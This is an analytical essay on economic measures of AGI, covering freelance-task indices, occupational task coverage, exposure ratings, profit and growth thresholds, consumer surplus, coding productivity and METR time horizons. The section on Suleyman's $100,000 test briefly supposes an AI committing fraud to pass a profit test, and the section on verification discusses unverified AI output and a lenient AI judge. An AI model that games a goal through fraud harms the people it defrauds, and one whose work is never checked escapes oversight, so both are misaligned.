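Mazeika and colleagues argue that their sample is closer to real freelance work than earlier tests, which mostly covered software, research and writing. But their comparison counts Upwork's categories rather than its jobs, so a small category has the same weight as a large one. They acknowledge that software makes up a larger share of jobs than of categories.

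The headline figure depends on the mix of work, so excluding content writing could have made a large difference. For example, if writing had made up a quarter of the projects and AI had completed 80% of those writing projects, the best rate in October 2025 would have been about 22% instead of 2.5%. The quarter and the 80% are invented for illustration.

Leaving out teamwork and conversations with clients probably has the opposite effect. As in GDPval, the brief contains everything the AI needs. Brand and Burnham think this is more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, but it still removes a part of the job that may be hard for AI.

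The human baseline is also stricter than it seems, because it is one professional's finished product, usually one that a client had already paid for. Another freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse, so an AI as good as a typical freelancer might score well below 100%.

### What low and high rates say about remote work

The 2.5% rate showed that in 2025 a client could almost never hand a project of this kind to AI and use the result. It does not measure the share of all remote work AI could do, because the index left out work that AI was already good at and gave no credit for drafts that a professional could have finished quickly. The problems were often basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions and missing parts in 35.7%, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

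Similarly, a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do two-fifths of remote work. Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, and someone has to find out which ones. The rate could also rise a lot without AI becoming a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including Fable 5.2, met its standard for employees. Epoch AI is only one employer, but its tasks come from a job rather than a marketplace for separate projects.

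A rate close to 100% would be much stronger evidence of general ability. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained specifically for the test, would probably have most of the mental skills that let people learn new jobs. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. The argument about all remote work is reasonable, but the team acknowledges that even a perfect RLI score would leave the kinds of work it excludes untested.

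The projects also stay the same while the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents November 2026 research with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. A fixed set of old projects can show how much past work AI can take over, but not how much new work clients will want people to do.

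## Task coverage, or the share of the economy's work that AI can do

Task coverage is the share of a list of work tasks that AI can do, or that people already use it for. It is the most direct way to check whether AI meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The list includes nearly everything people do for pay, while GDPval covers only a sample of office work.

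Recent figures range from 11.7% of all US wages to 94% of the tasks in computing occupations. Most of that gap comes from different definitions, not from disagreement about what AI can do.

### What "most" leaves open

The 2018 charter doesn't include a list of work or a rule for counting it. Anyone applying it would first have to decide whether physical work counts, since software alone can't cook, clean or build, and whether to measure work in tasks, hours or wages.

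"Outperform" could mean doing better than an average worker or the best one, and it could also require a lower cost. "Highly autonomous" seems to exclude an AI that a person must check every hour, even if the two together work much faster. The list also needs a date, because the work people do for pay changes.

OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published that year focus more on the present than the company's charter did.

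### O*NET's list of tasks

Most coverage measures use O*NET, the US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It groups 1,016 occupations into 23 job families (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*). One family, business and financial operations, includes accountants, whose tasks include preparing adjusting journal entries. Wang and colleagues found 5,806 tasks in the database that involve a computer.

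O*NET also describes work as activities that recur across jobs, such as getting information, and rates how important each activity is to each occupation. It uses the same occupation codes as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes employment and pay, so researchers can calculate how many people do a job and how much they earn in total.

However, the BLS data only gives wages for whole occupations, such as accountants. Any wage figure for a single task, such as adjusting journal entries, depends on an assumption about how to divide the salary.

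### Exposure ratings

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) rates tasks by whether a large language model could make them at least twice as fast, and researchers still commonly use these ratings. A task gets 1 if the model alone could achieve this speedup, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. If a job consists of three tasks that take equal time and are rated 1, 0.5 and 0, its exposure is 50%.

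Using these ratings, Anthropic calculated in March 2026 that exposure was 94% in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. A job with a perfect exposure score might only double in speed, because a task that AI makes twice as fast still takes half the original time. The 94% is therefore not the share of a programmer's job that AI could do. The ratings also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so some of the scores of zero are probably out of date.

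So far, an occupation's exposure has been a weak predictor of its overall employment growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) ranks more than 730 occupations by these ratings and tracks their employment at 25,000 US firms. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. The difference was much larger for workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and rose by 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers still disagree about how much of these differences is due to AI.

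### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the wage value of the skills that AI tools overlap with. The team, which includes researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, modeled 151 million US workers in 923 occupations and more than 32,000 skills. They then classified over 13,000 AI tools by the same skills.

A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool to perform relevant tasks. The index for an occupation weights each skill by how automatable, how important to the job and how common it is. Multiplying this index by wages and employment gives a total for the economy.

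Chopra and colleagues estimate that AI can technically perform work worth 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. The part where AI adoption is already visible, mainly in computing and technology, makes up 2.2% of wage value, or about $211 billion. They also estimate that AI can technically perform about 16% of classified labour tasks. That is higher than the 11.7% wage share, perhaps partly because counting tasks ignores how much each one pays.

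The index sets a low bar for quality, counting a skill if AI has demonstrated it in at least one context. Its scope is stricter, because it excludes what robots can do but still includes the wages of people who do physical jobs. Chopra and colleagues compared their skill profiles with workers' actual career moves and found that the profiles identified 85% of the common transitions. This is good evidence that the profiles describe jobs accurately, but it doesn't test whether AI can do the work.

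### What people use AI for

Anthropic can see which tasks people use Claude for. In March 2026, it introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which counts a task as covered if the 2023 ratings indicate that a language model could speed it up and Claude gets enough work-related use for it.

Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that people fully automate and half weight to tasks they do with Claude. It then averages these weights across each occupation's tasks, based on the share of time workers spend on each one. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 50% of the week on tasks that people fully automate, 20% on tasks they do with Claude, and 30% on tasks with no coverage. The bookkeeper's observed exposure is 50% plus half of 20%, or 60%.

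Observed exposure was 33% in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 94% from the ratings. Programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of US workers had zero coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

These figures probably understate the use of AI, since they cover only Anthropic's models. They also appear to rely on usage from November 2025 or earlier, which is old for a subject that changes this fast. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had not updated its public Economic Index dashboard since June.

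A gap between exposure and use can have causes other than the limits of AI. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as a task that a language model alone could speed up, but Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. The obstacle could be the law, the pharmacy's software or the need for a human check.

For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

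### What AI can do reliably

The fact that people use AI for a task doesn't show that the AI does it well. Anthropic (2026) estimated how often Claude succeeded at the tasks people gave it in November 2025, then recalculated each job's coverage using those success rates and the importance of each task. If a task made up half of a job and Claude succeeded at it 60% of the time, the task would add 30 percentage points to the job's coverage instead of 50.

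The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. These tasks came through the API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person an estimated 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in ordinary chats the rate would not fall to 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours, because users can correct Claude as they go.

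The API figure is closer to what the charter means by "highly autonomous", since the chat figure partly measures the user's skill. Neither figure comes from a controlled test, because Claude judged its own success and people had chosen tasks they thought it might manage. A 60% success rate is also far too low for tasks such as authorising drug refills, where mistakes are dangerous.

### Benchmarks mostly test software work

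Testing AI on tasks from across the whole O*NET list would give better evidence of reliability. Wang and colleagues looked at how close existing benchmarks come to this. They gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and sampled 10,288 of the tasks. They used GPT-5 to match each sampled task to O*NET's occupations and activities. For example, an instruction to write a sorting program would match the task of writing and maintaining computer programs. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with agreement of about 90%.

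The benchmarks concentrate heavily on software. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the research, counts 8,622 matches to computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million people in the US, but only 3,186 to office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million. Management is even more neglected relative to its value. Employers pay managers about $1.3 trillion a year, and 88% of management work is digital, but Wang and colleagues found that management accounts for just 1.4% of the matches. Legal work accounts for 0.3%.

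Benchmarks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they cover. They mostly test getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance to each job. They largely omit dealing with other people.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains (13 of O*NET's 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). No single benchmark covers more of either than GDPval, which reaches 47.8% of domains (11 families) and 58.5% of skills (24). These figures are less impressive than they look. Since the percentages match whole numbers of families exactly, a single matching example seems to be enough to count a whole family as covered.

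Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers have chosen work that is easy to specify and check. They accept that better software skills could also speed up other fields, since people use software almost everywhere. Their findings show that agent benchmarks provide little evidence about whether AI is good or bad at management or law.

### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Suppose a small accounting firm does ten kinds of task, which take 100 hours a week in total. AI can do eight of them, such as entering invoices and sending reminders. Assistants earning $30 an hour spend 50 hours a week on these eight. Partners earning $70 an hour spend the remaining 50 hours on the other two, advising clients and resolving disputes with the tax authority.

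| Counted by | Tasks AI can do | Tasks AI can't do | AI's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Hours | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Wages | $1,500 | $3,500 | 30% |

The same AI does most of the firm's work by the first count, exactly half by the second and well under half by the third.

The number of tasks is the least useful of the three measures because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. If the firm merged the eight tasks into two entries, "bookkeeping" and "correspondence", coverage would fall from 80% to 50%. Hours are better for estimating how much time AI could free. Wages are closest to the charter's phrase "economically valuable", but they also reflect how scarce a skill is and how well the people who have it can bargain.

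### Why covering 80% of the hours speeds up a job at most fivefold

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI can do 32 of those hours' work instantly. The worker still needs eight hours for the rest, so the same work takes a fifth of the time. More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the hours and does that part *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/s]

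Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. When AI works instantly, *f/s* is zero and only the human part matters:

| Share of hours AI covers | Speedup if AI is instant | Speedup if AI is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.3× |
| 80% | 5× | 1.7× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.8× |
| 99% | 100× | 2.0× |

The last column uses the minimum speedup required by the 2023 exposure ratings, which is another reason not to interpret 94% exposure as near-total automation. The fivefold figure also assumes that nobody checks the AI's work. With four hours of checking a week, the job would take 12 hours, and the speedup would fall to 3.3.

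AI developers expect far more coverage than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US workers how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said at least 80%, but only 5% of US workers did. The averages were 75% for Anthropic's staff and 28% for US workers, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. If those averages are shares of hours, they imply maximum speedups of 4x and about 1.4x, respectively.

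The tasks that AI can't do are bottlenecks, and they already lower estimates of its economic effect. Anthropic had calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Accounting for Claude's failures reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and accounting for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. But human attention had become the limit on what the agents could produce. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

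Some economists think bottlenecks also determine when jobs disappear. In an "O-ring" model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one badly done step can ruin the whole product. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that, if jobs work this way, employment might not change until AI has reached every task in a job to some degree. Anthropic's head of economics, McCrory (2026), wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that, as of August 2026, there was still no job in which AI systematically handled all the tasks.

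The fivefold limit applies only while the job stays the same. A firm might redesign its work to eliminate some of the remaining eight hours. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

### Work that task lists miss

Much of what makes someone good at a job is hard to write down. A manager may know which of two colleagues to ask first, or that a client's polite email means trouble. O*NET covers some of this work, since interacting with others is one of its four broad kinds of activity. But a list of separate tasks captures little of how someone decides what to do next or combines the tasks. AI could therefore do every listed task in isolation and still be unable to do the job.

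Anthropic's June survey supports this objection. Respondents estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do, and those with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. More experienced respondents were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other tasks.

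The survey is a reason to treat high coverage of a task list as an upper estimate of how much of a job AI can do, although people may overestimate how special their own skills are, and "never" is a very strong prediction.

### New tasks

AI creates work that no existing task list includes. At Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one, but any firm with many AI agents will need someone to decide what they should do, at least until AI can make those decisions.

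When people take up new tasks, the same AI's coverage can look much higher or lower depending on which tasks are counted. Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and AI takes over 50 of them. People use the time they save to do 50 new tasks that AI can't do. Coverage is 50% on the original list and 33% on a list of all 150 tasks. If statisticians drop the automated tasks because nobody does them for pay any more, coverage is zero.

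### Whether to measure before or after the economy adjusts

Farming shows how much the result depends on whether AI is measured against a past or current list of work. More than half of England's workers used to work in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. Farm machinery therefore outperforms people at most of the work on the old list, but it doesn't do most of the economy's valuable work today. As food became cheaper, people spent more of their income on other things, and workers moved into new jobs.

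One reply is to measure coverage after prices, wages and jobs have adjusted. AI would then meet the charter's definition only if it still did more than half of the valuable work. If it did, wages would make up much less than half of national income in a simple economic model where either people or machines do each task. Farm machinery fails this test, and so would AI that took over half of today's tasks so gradually that people kept moving into new ones, as they have with ordinary software.

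But measuring after the adjustment can make a huge change look trivial. If someone in 1800 had asked what share of today's economy depends on mechanised farming, the answer would have been tiny, as it would have been for top hats, even though only mechanised farming transformed how people live.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose remote work earns 60% of all wages, and AI learns to do all of it for almost nothing. People spend most of their money on things that still need human hands, such as nursing and building, and AI's share of the economy settles at 5%. This AI would count as a minor technology under the adjusted measure, even though it could do every remote job that existed when it arrived.

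Pricing AI's work at what people would charge for it would keep AI's share from collapsing just because AI was cheap. But it would inflate the share if AI produced a billion reports that nobody would have paid a person to write. It seems better to publish coverage of a fixed, dated list of tasks alongside coverage of the work people currently do for pay. If AI did well on the fixed list but kept failing at new jobs as they appeared, it would have automated a great deal of work without matching people's ability to learn new ones.

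## Profits, revenue and growth as measures of AGI

Task coverage estimates how much work AI could do. Other proposed measures of AGI count the money AI makes or the economic growth it causes. Money appeals to forecasters partly because it is hard to fake at scale. Many customers have to keep paying, whereas a developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark. Money also combines many tasks in one number. A profitable business has found customers, delivered something they wanted and kept its costs down, and nobody has to decide how to weight those tasks.

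The best-known proposals use very different thresholds: $1 million for a single AI, about $100 billion in total profits for OpenAI, and growth of 20% to 30% a year for the world economy.

### Suleyman's $100,000 test

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. A machine passes the original Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Suleyman doubted that this showed what a system could do or understand (Fortune, 2023).

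In Suleyman's test, an AI has to run a small business. It researches an opportunity in online retail, draws up blueprints for a product and finds a manufacturer, according to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. Suleyman calls this ability "artificial capable intelligence", meaning that a program can set goals and complete complex tasks with minimal human help. He regards it as a milestone on the way to AGI, so an AI that passed the test would not necessarily be an AGI.

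Suleyman gave the AI "a few months". Analytics India Magazine reports that the AI commentator Nina Schick later suggested six months, which would require the money to grow by about 47% a month. Turning $100,000 into $1 million means a profit of $900,000, but The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes a profit of $1 million. Counting sales instead of profit would make the test far too easy, since an AI could sell $1 million of goods at a loss.

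One success could also be luck. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten. If 100 AI agents each put their $100,000 on such a bet, about ten would pass the test, although the group would make no overall profit. A better version would run many copies of the AI and measure their average profit, including the failures.

The test has no appointed judge. An accountant could confirm the final balance, but someone would also have to check that no person had made the important decisions. By January 2026, Suleyman had added that the AI must make the money "legally", according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). The requirement is sensible because fraud would otherwise be one of the easier ways to pass, but it gives the judge more to investigate.

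The test has no human baseline either. Most people would not turn $100,000 into $1 million in six months, so an AI that fails could still be as good at business as most people. A narrow program that was exceptionally good at trading shares might pass the short form of the test that Suleyman used in 2026 without designing or selling a product.

In 2023, Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. In January 2026, he still described the $100,000 test as the next big milestone he was watching for.

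### The Microsoft-OpenAI AGI clause

For several years, reaching AGI would have had legal consequences under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had commercial rights only to what OpenAI called "pre-AGI" technology when the partnership began in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a deal needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter.

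The companies apparently chose a financial measure of AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The figure therefore reflected the limit on investors' returns, not how intelligent a system would have to be to earn it.

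The reported wording sets a total but no time limit. A company that made $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years without improving its product, and Apple has earned over $90 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones. The words "ability to generate" make the criterion harder to check than past profits, because someone has to forecast whether a new system could earn $100 billion. Requiring actual profits might have meant a long wait, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder noted.

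OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the criteria they would apply.

The panel's verdict would have been worth a lot of money. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. An independent panel would have reduced that conflict of interest, but it would still have had to decide what AGI means.

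The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies had tried a profit target and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates.

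### Economic growth as a definition

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such change is hard to measure, so some researchers define transformative AI by growth in gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%.

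*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar threshold but excludes growth that only recovers earlier losses. Growth counts as explosive if inflation-adjusted world product in one year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If world product fell from 100 to 70 in a catastrophe and recovered to 95 the next year, the 36% growth wouldn't count, because world product would still be below its old peak. The paper puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warns against high confidence in that estimate.

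National statistical agencies would verify the result, since world product is the sum of their figures. Unlike a company announcing its own AGI, they have no stake in whether anyone has built it. But they publish their estimates after the event and often revise them, so a growth test gives little warning, though it can confirm that AI has transformed the economy. The agencies also don't determine what caused the growth. There would be few explanations other than AI for 30% growth, but the cause of a rise from 3% to 5% could be disputed for a long time.

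AI might match people at every job without meeting either threshold. The research organisation RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it is fully autonomous and can replace human workers. Annual growth was higher in the second world by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND describes these results as an upper bound, because they assume that fully autonomous AI is safe and successfully deployed. Even if the world with assistive AI grew by 5% a year, adding 3.8 points would give only 8.8%. By Cotra's definition, AI that could replace every worker would then not be transformative. This strange conclusion suggests that the threshold is much too high for a test of AGI, although it may be right for identifying an economic revolution.

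### How better AI can earn less

Suppose one company has the only AI that can write good market reports. It sells a million a year at $100 each, and each costs $4 to produce, for a profit of $96 million. Then several rivals build equally good systems. The price falls to $5, and customers buy ten million reports a year. AI now does ten times as much work, but total revenue has fallen from $100 million to $50 million and total profits from $96 million to $10 million.

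The first company's profit mostly reflected its market power, meaning it could charge far more than its costs because customers had no alternative. AI would have scored highly on a profit test while one firm controlled it and poorly once everyone could use it. A company can also make its AI look better on this test by buying its main rival and raising prices, without improving its model.

Revenue also lags behind capability. An AI that could do all of a hospital's paperwork brings in no revenue from that work until the hospital has bought the system, connected it to patient records and trained the staff. Low revenue at that stage is due more to the time hospitals take to adopt the system than to limits in what it can do.

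### What free use is worth

Revenue also misses the value that people get from free tools. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes an estimate that generative AI gave US consumers an annual surplus of $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

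The estimate comes from a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They ran online choice experiments with 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026, and asked users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for one month. These are the results:

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI | 95 million | 115 million |
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $125 |
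| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Total value per year | $112 billion | $172 billion |

Multiplying 115 million users by an average value of $125 a month gives a total of about $172 billion a year. This total depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts, because the average is about 11 times the median. If every user had the median value, the total would be only about $16 billion.

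The method suits free products, which have no price to observe. However, people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a survey that asked what they would pay might give a much lower figure. The question also covers all generative AI tools at once, and losing just one would matter much less to someone who could switch to another.

Even a perfect estimate of consumer surplus would only partly measure what AI can do. A little under half of the increase from $112 billion to $172 billion came from growth in the number of users, which can happen without any change in the technology. Still, the gap between surplus and revenue is a serious problem for any test based on revenue. Stanford HAI says the surplus is far larger than generative AI's estimated US revenues, and cites a 2004 finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically captured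 only about 3% of the total social returns from major technologies.

### More code but few more releases

People using AI can complete far more tasks without producing much more for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this difference among more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who might be using AI privately.

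The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on a task. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with all three. But the increase shrank at each later stage of production:

| Output | Level with all three tools (1 = no AI) |
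|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A measure based on lines of code would have shown a revolution, while one based on releases would have shown a 30% improvement.

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the output of a stage is:

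Output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)

Here A is the material that AI helps to produce and H is human effort. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The formula is the one Fourati used to average AGI scores, with p set to −3. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because nobody has more time to review the code. The equal weights are for illustration, but any weights would produce a similar ceiling.

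Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total consumer use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which could be a large omission. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let them build it themselves (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Building software in-house can reduce measured sales, since a firm that writes its own program stops paying a supplier.

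In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's profit before interest and taxes. That share was essentially unchanged from the previous year, when IT Brief UK reported it as 39%, although more organisations were now using AI on a large scale. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its effect significant, and that share was also flat.

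These answers are weaker evidence about output than about profit. People may overestimate their own productivity, and few can isolate AI's effect on a whole company's accounts. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs and competition forces them to cut prices too, customers gain and profits stay the same. A flat 37% is therefore compatible with considerable economic progress, but it shows that individual productivity gains don't reliably raise company profits within a year.

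### Verification as the limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that growth will depend more on how much people can verify than on how much AI can produce. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

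They divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

This could explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread, since a user can judge the result in seconds. In a long engineering project, an expert may need weeks to find a hidden error. GDPval showed this problem on a small scale, since checking the AI's work removed most of the speedup.

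Firms may respond by skipping the checks, because a company that uses unverified AI keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises rapidly but much of it doesn't do what people wanted. This undermines one of the main reasons for using money as a measure, which is that revenue is hard to fake when buyers can tell good work from bad. If they can't, sales of worthless work count as much as sales of good work until the failures come to light.

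The argument is theoretical, and the results from GitHub support it only in part. They show that human stages of production limit the benefits of AI, but the obstacle could be deciding what to build or finding users, as well as checking code. Verification may also come to require less human time. Automated tests already check some software, and on the Remote Labor Index an AI critic helped other AI systems correct their work. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checking AI creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. The index's AI judge, for example, was far too lenient. But an imperfect check can still save human time, so the limit is probably less rigid than in their model.

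### Whether AGI is an economic milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AGI as an economic threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which had clearly worked and had immediate effects on the world. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor immediate effects, because AI affects the economy only as people build products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

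Narayanan and Kapoor's most persuasive argument about economic definitions of AGI in general is that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on the world as well as on the AI. For instance, however capable an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher, because society shouldn't let it carry out large medical experiments on people by itself. An AI's economic effects also depend on decisions people make after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could recognise AGI defined this way only in retrospect. They also expect people to move to new tasks, as farm workers did.

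They are also sceptical about economic growth. They accept that AGI might eventually lead to growth of 10% a year, but see no clear account of how it would. Annual growth averaged less than 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, and they expect the sectors where AI helps least to hold back the rest.

One argument for using revenue as a measure is that sales have risen quickly as models have improved. Stanford HAI puts annualised revenue (the yearly total if current sales continued) at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic as of about the start of 2026. OpenAI's revenue initially grew faster after passing $1 billion a year than Uber's or the vaccine maker Moderna's did. Generative AI also reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The GitHub study offers more direct evidence, because the effects grew with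 each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches.

This evidence makes it hard to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the past and present of AI are completely inconsistent with rapid economic effects from rapid technical progress. But revenue is a much better guide to the direction of progress than to its level. OpenAI's revenue was about 470 times that of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, but much of that gap comes from brand, distribution and access to computing power rather than more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $44 billion is large for such young companies, but it is less than 4% of the $1.2 trillion of US wages that the Iceberg Index links to skills AI can already perform. We can't tell from revenue alone whether the index greatly overstates what AI can do or most of AI's ability has yet to produce sales.

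## Human time and cost as units of AI ability

Revenue depends on prices and adoption as well as on what AI can do. METR, a research non-profit, measures ability more directly, using time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. By November 2026, the reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week.

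METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra can work unattended for a week.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each consists of written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task.

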